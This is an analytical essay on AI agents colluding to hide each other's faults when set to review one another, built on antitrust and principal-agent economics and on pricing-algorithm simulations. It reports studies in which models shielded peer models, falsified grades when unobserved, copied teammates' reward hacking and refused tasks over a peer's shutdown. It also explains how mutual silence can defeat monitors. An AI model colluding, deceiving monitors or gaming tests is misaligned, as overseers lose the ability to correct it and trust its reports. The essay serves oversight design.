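# Collusion among AI agents that monitor each other: the evidence from pricing algorithms and the tools of antitrust

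## What collusion is, and why AI agents are set to check each other

Parties collude when they should act independently but instead coordinate for their own gain in a way that harms someone else. The textbook example is sellers keeping prices high together. AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks with little human direction, might also collude. Companies have begun to let some agents check the work of others. If the checking agents learned not to report faults, the humans in charge would lose a safeguard and might not notice.

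Suppose a company runs two coding agents, A and B, on the same software, and each reviews the changes the other writes. The engineers read only the reviews, and a change with a clean review goes live. One day A submits a change that makes the refund system pay some customers twice, and B's review lists no faults.

The engineers here are the overseer, the human or organisation the agents work for and must report to (economists say "principal"). In this exchange, A is the worker and B is the checker. The arrangement is mutual monitoring, because the agents swap roles and the overseer expects each to report the other's faults. If both withhold those reports, the result is mutual silence. B's clean review could be a sign of mutual silence, or B could have missed the bug, and the engineers can't tell which.

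### Why overseers hand over the checking

The example is only a little simplified. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90 percent of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A second agent reviews each change without seeing the conversation that produced it. More agents then look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and a classifier decides whether two people, one person or nobody must approve the change. Meta uses a similar system for changes it rates as low-risk. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000, some of them written by AI and merged with no human review. Engineers were a third as likely to revert a change that had gone through the system as one that had not.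 That is weak evidence of good reviewing, since the system admits only changes that already look safe.

Most companies have not gone so far. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, which a vendor of AI code review sponsored. Of the respondents, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it merges, though 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. However, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail.

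The main reason for the shift is volume. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). Agents are also fast. One change at Anthropic went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Agents are cheap, too. Shen, Zhang and Wang paid $23.30 for 270 reviews by Claude Opus 5.5, about nine cents each (*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 2026).

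Whoever delegates work usually knows less about it than whoever does it, which economists call the principal-agent problem. The usual remedy is monitoring. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that ordinary monitoring can cope with agents that work at such speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret. Agents that monitor other agents can keep pace, but the overseer has then delegated the monitoring as well as the work, and the monitoring agent needs watching too.

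Code review is one of four main forms of the arrangement:

- In cross-review, agents inspect each other's finished work.
- A model grader scores another model's output, sometimes to decide which behaviour training should reinforce.
- In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two agents argue for opposing answers before a judge, so that each has a reason to expose the other's errors.
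- Under peer reporting, an agent that comes across another agent's misconduct tells the overseer; Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, suggest dedicated "whistleblower agents" that earn rewards for doing so.

Scalable oversight is supervision that keeps up as AI systems outgrow what humans can check directly, and most proposals for it rely on models to supervise other models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that these proposals depend on the judge remaining informative when the model it is judging is wrong.

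### The repeated price game

The theory of collusion comes from markets. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each sets its price every morning. If each charges the most profitable price given what the other charges, each earns 10 a day, which is the competitive benchmark. If both charge what a single owner of the two stations would charge, each earns 20, the monopoly outcome. But when both charge the monopoly price, either station can undercut the other and earn 30 that day, while its rival earns 5. If they competed for only one day, both would cut their prices and earn 10.

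High prices can hold when the stations compete repeatedly. If each station charges the monopoly price until the other undercuts it, then returns permanently to the competitive price, undercutting brings an extra 10 today but costs 10 on every later day. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. The discounted losses add up to 10 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …), or 10δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds the gain of 10 when δ is above one half. A punishment lasting only three days also sustains high prices if δ is above roughly 0.54.

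Economists call any price above the competitive benchmark supracompetitive, whatever its cause. They often express the result as a profit gain, Δ, which is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 at joint monopoly. If the stations earn 17 each, Δ is 0.7.

The two owners might agree over dinner to charge high prices. This is explicit collusion, and Idowu and colleagues give secret meetings and written agreements as examples. Or each owner might watch the other's price board and match it without communicating, which is tacit collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements. Sellers who never communicate may therefore be out of its reach.

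Many economists use a stricter definition of collusion, under which high prices are not enough. Calvano and colleagues, quoting the economist Joseph Harrington, require a reward-punishment scheme, in which each seller cooperates as long as the other does and retaliates for a time when the other deviates. They require this because sellers can also end up with high prices by mistake. In 2008 the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak let simple learning algorithms choose how much to produce. The algorithms produced less than the one-round equilibrium, which pushed prices up, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. Yet output fell even further when the algorithms were short-sighted and had no memory of past actions, which meant they could not punish anyone. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those algorithms had failed to learn their best strategy. The pricing algorithms in Calvano and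 colleagues' own simulations did punish deviations.

The distinction matters in practice. A firm would soon drop software that loses it money by mistake, and better learning should remove the mistake. Better learning does not protect against a reward-punishment scheme, because each seller already does well by keeping to it.

### From prices to reports

When agents monitor each other, reporting a fault is the equivalent of cutting the price. Suppose B earns credit for each real fault it finds, and A loses standing for each fault in its work. B therefore does best on any single change by reporting the faults it finds. But if both agents stay quiet for months, both keep clean records, and the unreported bugs harm the overseer. This silence is collusion in the strict sense if each agent can see the faults, would gain in the current round by reporting them, and holds back because the other would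 otherwise retaliate, for instance by reviewing its next changes more harshly.

The second condition is easy to overlook. If B gets nothing for a report and reporting takes effort, B's best choice is to stay silent, even if it never meets A again. Silence is then the competitive benchmark, and there is no agreement between A and B to break. The overseer could fix this incentive problem by rewarding reports.

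Writers on AI safety often use the word more loosely. Idowu and colleagues, for example, use it for any undesired cooperation between autonomous agents. An overseer might well prefer that usage, since customers get their double refunds no matter why B didn't report the bug. But a pact and an oversight need different remedies. Immunity for the first agent to confess might break up a pact, but it would do nothing for a checker that never saw the bug.

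### Four reasons for a missing report

When a checker shares a worker's blind spot, it misses the fault for the same reason that the worker made it. In one experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed code from its own model family, including a function that used the wrong interpolation method. In all five reviews, Claude objected to a sorting assumption instead and declared the implementation correct. In an earlier experiment with more familiar kinds of bugs, Claude found every bug in every run.

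Checkers also miss many faults for ordinary reasons. Shen and colleagues gave three Claude models patches to review that passed the usual tests but failed stricter ones. At every effort setting, the models accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, though, the task may not have required what the failing test checked. Shared errors are worse than ordinary ones because they cluster where the work is already wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that errors grow more alike as models become more capable, so progress in AI may not solve the problem.

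**Partiality** occurs when the checker sees the fault but shields the worker. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers only told each model about its past interactions with another model, and all eight acted to protect that peer in some way, more strongly when the peer had been cooperative. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that in some runs a critic model appeared to grade its peer accurately when the setting suggested that humans were monitoring, and then falsified the scores when it did not. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the effect of the peer's quality. It also recorded cases in which a model, most often a Claude model, openly refused the task because it considered the peer's shutdown unethical, which at least lets the overseer see that something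 is wrong.

A favour to a cooperative peer looks much like a reward, but it isn't collusion in the strict sense unless it also depends on what the peer does next.

An agent may drop a rule because it sees others break it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. When the agents' shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The agents in this experiment were workers, but it is natural to infer that a checker that reads a long record of approvals of obviously faulty work may approve the next fault too.

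**Collusion proper.** Suppose B does report the refund bug. For the next ten changes, A flags every trivial fault in B's code and holds up its work. B then stops reporting A's faults, A's reviews become lenient again, and from then on neither reports anything serious. The agents never exchange a message about this. This invented example has the same structure as the petrol stations' arrangement, including the temporary punishment.

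### How an overseer could tell them apart

All four explanations would result in fewer reports, so an overseer can't tell them apart by counting reports. The overseer has to change something and see what happens. The table shows the response expected under each explanation if it is the only one that applies.

| Reason for silence | Use a checker from another developer | Hide the worker's identity and history | Remove examples of bad practice | Make the checker report one fault, then watch the worker's reviews of it |
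|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | More reports, unless the newcomer shares it | No change | No change | No retaliation |
| Partiality | More reports, unless the newcomer is partial too | More reports | No change | No retaliation |
| Imitation | Depends on how readily the newcomer imitates | No change | More reports | No retaliation |
| Collusion proper | More reports, at least at first | More reports | Little change | Retaliation for a time, then renewed silence |

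Replacing the checker is the easiest of these to try, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. One review by the model that had produced the material plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, against 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. The second model may have caught errors that the original tends to miss, or it may simply have been a better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model. A swap that reveals no new errors also proves little, because the replacement may miss the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors across vendors and even across two different kinds of judge.

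A more direct test for blind spots is to show the checker the same fault in a separate session and ask about it. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers returned 89 pieces of provably vulnerable code to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models correctly flagged 70. If a checker flags a fault when asked but passes over it in its regular reviews, it is evidently able to detect it. But a pointed question about security directs the checker's attention in a way that a general review does not, so one such discrepancy doesn't prove bad faith.

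Hiding the worker's identity should increase reports under both partiality and collusion, because a monitor must know whose work it is checking to return a favour or retaliate. Only the forced report distinguishes partiality from collusion. If A flags more faults in B's work afterwards, the overseer must also rule out the possibility that B's work has simply become worse. Planting the same known faults in B's changes before and after the forced report would show whether A's reporting had changed.

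## When agents who watch each other cooperate against their principal

Economists have studied collusion more closely than the other three reasons for a missing report, though they had human monitors such as foremen and auditors in mind. They first studied cases in which only one party checks the other. Jean Tirole's 1986 model has a principal, a supervisor and an agent, who correspond to the overseer, the checker and the worker. The checker may discover something the worker wants to hide, and the worker can pay the checker to keep quiet about it.

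### The side deal

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the problem. A job costs the worker 4 if it is easy and 10 if it is hard. The overseer can't tell which it is and needs it done either way, so she pays 10, and the worker makes a profit of 6 on easy jobs. She therefore employs a checker, who sometimes finds proof that a job is easy. If the checker honestly reports that proof, the overseer pays the worker only 4 and saves 6.

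But the worker would pay the checker up to 6 to hide the proof. To outbid the worker, the overseer must pay the checker 6 for handing it in, which uses up her whole saving. She can recover some of this because a checker who expects occasional bonuses may accept a lower salary, though one who dislikes an uncertain income will want something extra for the risk. A bribe may also lose value because both sides have to keep it secret. If a bribe of 6 is worth only 4 to the checker, a bonus of 4 is enough and the overseer keeps 2. Nobody ends up paying a bribe, but the threat of collusion still costs the overseer whatever she spends to prevent it.

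According to Baliga's summary in *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information*, Tirole found that the checker is still worth employing if the evidence is "hard", meaning that the checker can hide it but the overseer can verify it. *On monitoring and collusion in hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) showed a stronger result for the case where the checker monitors the worker's effort. If the checker can conceal evidence but not forge it, collusion adds nothing to the overseer's costs, whatever penalty she can impose on the worker.

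Suppose an overseer promises a checker more for proof of shirking than the worker could pay the checker to hide it. A worker who knows this expects to be exposed and doesn't shirk, so the overseer never has to pay the bonus. But the worker doesn't choose whether a job is easy. Offering a bonus for proof that it is doesn't make easy jobs rarer, so the overseer has to pay each time the checker provides proof. The scheme would break down if the checker could forge evidence, because the checker could invent it to collect the bonus or threaten to do so unless the worker paid.

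In code review, a failing test is close to hard evidence. The engineers can run it themselves, so B can leave it out of a review but can't easily fake it. Much of a review is softer evidence, such as an opinion that a design is fragile. Kessler's result also carries over imperfectly because honest agents write bugs too, so an overseer who rewards bug reports will reward many of them even if no agent ever cuts a corner. Still, Baliga shows that a checker with only soft evidence can be worth employing, even when nobody can verify its reports and all three parties can collude.

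The checker may also agree not to look at all. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this kind of deal to Tirole's model and found that the overseer can ignore it if checking takes little effort and is likely to find something. Von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018), in *Sweet Lemons*, got a more hopeful result, in which the overseer prevents collusion entirely through rules that leave the worker and the checker with different information.

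Most of this work assumes that the worker and the checker can make a binding secret deal, which two coding agents have no obvious way to do. In *Monitoring and Collusion*, Acemoglu (1994) asked whether collusion can survive without an enforceable deal. His manager wants every project to continue, good or bad, and always tells the shareholders that prospects are good. An auditor sometimes discovers that they aren't. An honest auditor is worth (1 − p)(1 − r)(L − R) to the shareholders, where p is the chance that the project is good, r is the chance that the auditor misses a bad one, L is the price the firm's assets would fetch, and R is the average return on a bad project.

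In this model, the auditor keeps quiet without a bribe because she earns more from this client than she could elsewhere and wants to keep it. This works only if the manager can dismiss her without alarming the shareholders, so there must be innocent reasons for dismissing auditors. Giving the auditor extra duties supplies such reasons and so makes collusion easier. Bonuses can also backfire, because they give her more to lose if she is dismissed. Acemoglu also finds that whether the same auditor does best to speak up or stay silent may depend on what other auditors do, because their conduct affects whether the manager's threat of dismissal is credible.

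### Borrowers who vouch for each other

In all these models, the checker has no task besides checking. Varian (1989), in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, instead studied agents in the same position who watch one another. His example was the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which lent small sums to people in groups of about five. Two members borrowed first, the next two could apply only if those two repaid, and the fifth came last. Varian cites a loan recovery rate of 98 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent for conventional lenders in the country. We can't tell from these figures how much of the difference was due to peer pressure, because the bank also differed from other lenders in other ways.

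In Varian's model of how such groups form, a good borrower turns a loan of 1 into V, which is more than 1, and a bad borrower turns it into nothing. The bank can interview a borrower to find out which kind they are, at a cost of K. If K is greater than V − 1, interviewing each borrower costs more than a good loan yields. So the bank asks borrowers to form groups of n and interviews one member of each group at random. The whole group gets loans only if that member is good. If the groups contain only good borrowers, the scheme is profitable when n(V − 1) exceeds K, which is true if n is large enough.

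The groups contain only good borrowers if the members keep the bad ones out. Suppose a bad borrower asks to join n good ones. He will get a loan of 1 and has no productive use for it, so he can offer each of them a bribe of up to 1/n. A member who refuses gets V − 1 for certain. A member who accepts gets nothing if the bank happens to interview the bad borrower, which has a chance of 1/(n + 1), and otherwise gets V − 1 plus the bribe. Refusing is better if

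n/(n + 1) × (V − 1 + 1/n) < V − 1.

Multiplying out gives n(V − 1) + 1 < (n + 1)(V − 1), which reduces to V > 2. Members turn the bad borrower away only if their own projects more than double the money. If V is 1.5 and there are four good members, refusing is worth 0.5 to each and accepting is worth 0.6. A larger group doesn't help, because the lower chance that the bank will interview the bad borrower exactly offsets the smaller bribe each member receives.

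Lending in sequence does help, because members then suffer from a bad borrower's failure even when the bank doesn't catch him. If the bank makes the loans one at a time and stops when somebody fails to repay, a member who accepts the bribe has an even chance of being behind the bad borrower in the queue, and would then get the bribe but no loan. The condition for refusing becomes V − 1 > 2/(n + 2), so with four good members V only has to exceed about 1.33. In the example with V at 1.5, accepting is now worth 0.4 and refusing is still worth 0.5. As the group grows, the required V falls towards 1.

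In a published comment, *Monitoring Agents With Other Agents*, Wernerfelt (1990) pointed out that Varian's scheme depends on borrowers being able to recognise a bad risk more cheaply than the bank can. He suspected that specialists such as credit bureaus would do this better in large markets, and cited the absence of such lending groups in the West at the time as anecdotal support. Overseers of AI agents have a similar choice between letting the agents check each other and paying for a separate checker.

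Varian also asked what happens when agents insure each other against bad luck. The overseer gains if they share risks she can't observe, because she can then pay them less for bearing risk. But if they share risks she can observe, they undo the incentives she gave them, which leaves her worse off.

### The same watching under different pay

Repeated contact makes both kinds of cooperation stronger. Arya, Fellingham and Glover (1997) showed in *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives* that an overseer can offer weaker bonuses when a team of managers repeats a task, because the managers give each other reasons to work. Tying each manager's pay to the group's result makes the managers care what the others do and lets them punish one another.

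Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, gives an example with two managers who share a project for two periods. Working costs each of them 1 per period. The project succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work, 0.4 if one does and 0.3 if neither does, and the overseer sees only whether it succeeded. In a single period, she has to pay each manager 2.5 for a success to get both to work. If one manager is working, the other's effort adds 0.4 to the chance of success, and 0.4 × 2.5 just covers the cost of that effort. At that bonus, each manager earns 1 if both work and 0.75 if both shirk, and in either case neither gains by being the only one to switch.

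The overseer pays a bonus of 2 in the first period and 2.5 in the second. With a bonus of 2, a manager who shirks while the other works earns 0.8 instead of 0.6. But the other manager sees this and can respond by shirking in the second period, which costs the first shirker 0.25. That loss exceeds the gain of 0.2, so both work from the start and the overseer saves a fifth of the first bonus.

Economists call this mutual monitoring, though the managers discipline each other directly and tell the overseer nothing. *Relational Contracts as a Foundation for Bonus Pools* (Glover and Xue, 2014) shows that agents can also use this ability against her, in a model where two agents with separate projects see each other's effort indefinitely. How she pays them determines whether they use it for or against her. The table uses one set of success rates from the paper, 0.7 for an agent that works and 0.5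 for one that shirks, with invented bonuses. Working costs 1, as before, and each entry is an agent's average earnings per round.

| Bonus | Both work | Both shirk | Works while partner shirks | Shirks while partner works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint: 6 if both succeed | 1.94 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 2.10 |
| Relative: 20 for succeeding when the partner fails | 3.20 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| Individual: 6 for succeeding | 3.20 | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.00 |

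Under joint pay, an agent that cared only about the current round would shirk. But both agents are better off if both work, and with enough rounds ahead they can hold each other to working. Under relative pay, working is best in any single round, but both agents earn more if both shirk, and repeated contact lets them hold each other to shirking. Under individual pay, neither agent can affect what the other earns, so they have nothing to collude on.

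Agents on relative pay could also take turns working, so that each succeeds every other round while the other shirks. They would average 4.50, less than if both always shirked, but this pact would be harder for the overseer to break. Suppose that after any deviation both agents work in every later round. An agent whose turn it is to shirk gains only 0.20 by working instead, so taking turns can be sustained with a discount factor δ as low as about 0.07, compared with about 0.36 for joint shirking. In Glover and Xue's model, the overseer sometimes pays agents a little even when both fail, because this can make their incomes independent and remove the attraction of taking turns.

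A fixed bonus pool that the overseer divides among the agents has a similar weakness. In *Relational Contracts With and Between Agents*, Baldenius and Glover (2010) find that collusion over such a pool costs most to prevent when the agents expect to work together for a long time. They suggest rotating jobs, which shortens the agents' time together without shortening their time with the firm.

There is little evidence from real firms, and it mostly concerns cooperation that helps the principal. Glover cites a 2012 study of top executives by Bushman and colleagues. Its results are consistent with less free-riding in teams that have served together longer.

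The two coding agents in the refund example are rewarded roughly on relative performance, since B gains credit for finding faults that lower A's standing. Rewarding both agents when the software runs without failures would be closer to rewarding joint performance, and it would give B a reason to report A's bugs. But the engineers would have to measure the failures themselves, because rewarding both agents for clean reviews would encourage B to overlook bugs.

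### A pact of silence in numbers

Glover notes in passing that agents who can inform on each other may tacitly agree not to if they work together repeatedly. He associates informing with the end of a relationship, as when former employees report their old firm. A small example, again with invented numbers, shows how long a relationship has to last before agents do better by staying silent than by informing.

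Agents A and B check each other's work every round. Each can cut a corner, which gains it g = 1, and each sees whether the other did. Each then decides whether to report the other. A report gives the reporting agent a reward of b = 3 and the other agent a penalty of F = 10.

If the two agents meet only once, each will report any cut corner it sees, because reporting earns it 3. Cutting a corner would therefore yield 1 − 10 = −9, so both work honestly and earn 0, which is the competitive benchmark for this example.

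Now suppose they meet every round and follow a simple rule. Both cut corners and neither reports, until one of them does. After that, both work honestly for good and report any corner the other cuts. An agent that keeps to the rule earns 1 in every round, and with later rounds discounted by δ this is worth

g + δg + δ²g + … = g/(1 − δ).

The best way to break the pact is to cut a corner and report the other agent in the same round. That earns g + b = 4 at once and 0 from then on. Silence therefore holds if

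g/(1 − δ) ≥ g + b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives g ≥ (g + b) − δ(g + b), and hence

δ ≥ b/(g + b) = 3/4.

Betrayal is worth 4. If δ is 0.9, silence is worth 10, so the agents keep the pact. If δ is 0.5, silence is worth only 2, so each agent reports. One can also read δ as the chance that the two agents will meet for another round. If that chance is 0.75, they can expect four rounds together, including the present one, and four rounds of silence are worth the same as one betrayal.

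The penalty F doesn't appear in the condition because the agent that breaks the pact does so while the other is still silent, and so goes unreported. Once the pact has collapsed, F must exceed g for the agents to stop cutting corners. Otherwise, the collapse wouldn't punish them.

Agents might return to silence after a while instead of punishing a betrayal permanently. If they return after ten rounds of honest work, δ has to be slightly higher, at about 0.76. Three rounds of punishment were enough for the petrol stations but are too few here for any δ below 1, because an agent gains three extra units at once by betraying and loses less than one, after discounting, in each round of punishment.

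The result requires that the agents interact repeatedly, that each learns when the other reports it, and that both are patient. If both know which round is the last, each will report in that round because it can't be punished afterward. Staying silent in the round before then brings no later benefit, so each will report there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. A fixed end date doesn't always prevent cooperation. Glover's two managers know that the second period is the last, but they still cooperate because that period has two possible stable patterns of behavior, and they can use the better one as a reward. The reporting example has no such reward because only honest work is stable in the last round.

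An agent must also find out that the other has reported it before it can retaliate. Here it can tell from the loss of 10, unless the overseer conceals or delays that loss. The value of δ reflects patience, and depends partly on the agents and partly on how often the overseer pairs them. Audits would change the calculation by changing the penalty for silence, leniency by changing the reward for reporting, and hidden reports by changing what the other agent can see.

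Even when δ is well above 0.75, the calculation shows only that silence can last once it exists. Honest work with prompt reporting is also stable at any δ, because an agent that starts cutting corners alone gets reported and loses 9. Glover and Xue avoid this ambiguity by designing pay so that no other stable pattern would be better for both agents. They implicitly assume that agents will find any pact that benefits them both, which is a sensible precaution when writing a contract but not a prediction about what agents will learn. If two agents start out honest and never communicate, whichever first cuts a corner risks losing 10 before it knows whether the other will go along.

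## Simulated pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Like agents that start out honest, sellers that start out competing have no easy way to begin colluding, because the first to raise its price loses customers until the others follow. To study whether learning algorithms can overcome this problem, economists have them set prices against each other in simulated markets, often for hundreds of thousands of rounds. Many of these studies use a simple method called Q-learning.

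### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning seller keeps a table with a row for each situation, such as the prices both sellers charged in the last round, and a column for each price it could charge now. Each entry is an estimate of this round's profit plus all later profits from charging that price in that situation, with later profits discounted by δ per round. The algorithm has no model of its customers or its rival and updates the table only from experience.

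Take the two petrol stations again, which earn 20 a day each at the high price and 10 each at the low one, while a station that undercuts the other earns 30. If δ is 0.95, high prices forever are worth 20/(1 − 0.95) = 400 to each station, and low prices forever are worth 200. Partway through learning, one station's table might look like this (the values are invented):

| Yesterday's prices (own, rival's) | Value of charging high today | Value of charging low today |
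|---|---|---|
| High, high | 300 | 310 |
| High, low | 240 | 255 |
| Low, high | 250 | 260 |
| Low, low | 270 | 245 |

Suppose both stations charged the high price yesterday. The low price has the larger entry in that row, so the station undercuts its rival and earns 30. Tomorrow it will be in the "low, high" row, where the best entry is 260. It now updates the one entry it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next row)

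The learning rate α determines how far a single experience moves the estimate. If α is 0.15, the new value is 0.85 × 310 + 0.15 × (30 + 0.95 × 260), or about 305.

The entry fell even though the day's profit was good, because undercutting led to a row with low values. If the same thing happens twice more and the 260 doesn't change, the entry drops to about 297, and the station starts charging the high price in this situation. The "low, high" row will have low values if the rival tends to respond to undercutting by cutting its price. The station can therefore learn to avoid retaliation without any notion of what a rival is.

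The algorithm sometimes picks a price at random, because it could miss better prices if it always chose the one that currently looked best. In the main studies, the chance of a random price in round t is e^(−βt), which starts at 1 and falls towards 0. With β at 0.000004, it is still 67% after 100,000 rounds but only 2% after a million. Under fairly mild conditions, a single Q-learner in a stable environment will eventually find the best strategy. Two that learn at the same time have no such guarantee, because each is adapting to a rival that keeps changing, so researchers have to run the simulation and check what the sellers have learned.

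### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Calvano and colleagues gave each of two sellers 15 possible prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The sellers' products were similar but not identical, so the more expensive seller kept some of its customers. Each seller remembered only the two prices from the last round, so there were 225 possible situations and 3,375 entries in each table. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of α and β. A session ended when neither seller's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds.

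Nearly all the sessions settled down in this way. At the midpoint of the grid of settings, they took 850,000 rounds on average to do so, by which time the algorithms had practically stopped setting prices at random. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as a monopolist's.

In the setting studied most closely, the average profit gain was 85%. By the end of learning, each seller's strategy was a best response to the other's in about half of the sessions, and the sellers came close in the rest. Across all sessions, they fell short of the best response by only 0.2% on average, so a seller had very little to gain from a different strategy.

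To find out what kept the sellers from undercutting each other, Calvano and colleagues took control of one of them after learning had finished and made it cut its price for a single round. The other seller then cut its price too. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 on average, however large the forced cut was. The competitive price in this market was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. After both cuts, prices climbed gradually, and in most cases they were back at their old level after five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the seller forced to cut its price ended up worse off, typically losing 3 to 4% of its discounted profit.

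More surprisingly, after a small forced cut, the manipulated seller lowered its price further as soon as it could set its own price again. This makes sense for a seller that has learned that a price war follows a cut, because keeping its price up would only lose it customers. A system that simply drifts back to its resting point would have raised its price instead.

None of the sellers learned to retaliate permanently, unlike the petrol stations in the first version of that example. Random experiments would have set off permanent retaliation early on and trapped both sellers at low prices. The punishments they learned were temporary, so cooperation could restart.

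If retaliation was holding prices up, they should fall when sellers can't retaliate or don't care about retaliation. The researchers first tested sellers without memory, which can't respond to a price cut. Their profit gain was only slightly above the maximum of about 12% that the coarse list of prices could produce by itself. They also tested sellers with a lower δ, which care less about future profits and so have less reason to avoid punishment. As δ fell to 0.35, the profit gain dropped from over 80% to 16%. It rose slightly at even lower values, which theory doesn't predict. The researchers suspect that a low δ also interferes with learning.

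Adding sellers weakened collusion but did not end it. The profit gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Part of this decline may come from poorer learning, because each seller's table grew to about 50,000 entries with three sellers and more than 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stayed the same. With more exploration, the gain for three sellers rose to about 75%. Collusion weakened most when one seller entered and left the market at random. The gain then fell below 60%, punishments were mild, and undercutting was profitable in a sizable fraction of cases.

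Each seller also learned a strategy specific to its partner. The researchers split up pairs whose pricing had settled, gave each seller a new partner and switched off random exploration. The profit gain fell at once from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the time the original learning took.

### Sellers who take turns

Pricing programs probably don't all update at the same instant. In Klein's (2018) *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, two Q-learning sellers took turns changing their prices, each using only the rival's current price. Their products were identical, so the cheaper seller got every customer.

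When there were few prices to choose from, the sellers often settled into a collusive equilibrium supported by punishment. As the number of prices grew, they more often fell into cycles, undercutting each other step by step until one of them jumped back to a high price and the undercutting resumed. The cycles kept average prices above the competitive benchmark, but they generally weren't an equilibrium, so at least one seller could usually have done better by changing its strategy.

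Code reviewers also act in turn, and they often have only a few options, such as approving a change or sending it back. If Klein's result carries over, having so few options would make it easier for them to collude than if they had to agree on a detailed score.

### Sellers who cannot see each other's choices

In the studies so far, each seller knew exactly what the other had charged. Agents that check each other often have less information. One agent might find out that a fault in its code was caught without learning whether the other agent reported it or the engineers' own tests found it.

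The closest simulation is by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*. Two sellers decide how much to produce and then see only the market price, which equals demand minus their total output. Demand is 290 or 310, with equal probability. If the sellers compete, each produces 100, but their joint profit is highest if each produces 75.

Suppose each seller produces 75. The price is then 160 when demand is high and 140 when it is low. If one seller secretly raises its output to 95 when demand is high, the price is also 140, so the other seller can't tell whether its rival cheated or demand was low. Ignoring low prices would let its rival cheat freely, but responding to them means it will sometimes punish a rival that hasn't cheated.

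The algorithms learned to produce more, on average, the lower the price had been in the previous round. But the increase was small enough for the price to recover a little each time, so the next response was milder, and the price war ended over several rounds. These shrinking responses ended the punishment even though the algorithms remembered only one round and had no way to track how long it had lasted. Both cheating and low demand set off these price wars.

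The average profit gain was 76%. Some of the shortfall from full collusion comes from random demand itself, which makes learning harder even when sellers can see everything. Calzolari and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing several versions of the market:

| What each seller could see | Constant demand | Demand of 290 or 310 | Demand from 250 to 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's output | 84.2% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
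| Only the market price | 89.6% | 76.3% | 71.9% |

When demand is constant, sellers can infer their rival's output from the price, so seeing only the price doesn't put them at a disadvantage. They even did slightly better that way, possibly because their tables were smaller. Moving from constant demand to the small shocks reduced the gain by 13.4 points when sellers saw only the price, but by 4.4 points when they saw everything. Not seeing the rival's output therefore accounts for about 9 points of the reduction. For the larger shocks, the same calculation gives nearly 18 points. Under those shocks, sellers ignored small price drops and punished only the big ones. With the smaller shocks, the gain was still 73% with three sellers and 67% with four.

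These results suggest that hiding reports from the agents would weaken mutual silence but might not end it, because each agent could still draw conclusions from what happens to it. But the sellers had a lot of information, since about two thirds of the possible prices revealed the rival's output exactly. An overseer might be able to leave agents with much less.

### Objections to calling this collusion

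*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) is the most detailed criticism. It uses a version of Calvano and colleagues' market with only two prices, the competitive price and the monopoly price. This leaves 256 possible pairs of strategies, few enough to check them all.

Their main objection is that the learning is far too slow to matter to a firm. If δ is 0.95, everything a seller earns after round 165 adds less than 0.1% to the total discounted profit it is trying to maximise. Yet during those 165 rounds, the algorithms choose almost every price at random. They earn more than competitive profits then, but only because most of the available prices are above the competitive level. If the available prices were centred on the competitive one, random pricing would earn 22% less than competitive pricing. A δ closer to 1 would make later rounds count for more, but in the two-price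 market the share of sessions that ended in collusion fell towards zero as δ approached 1.

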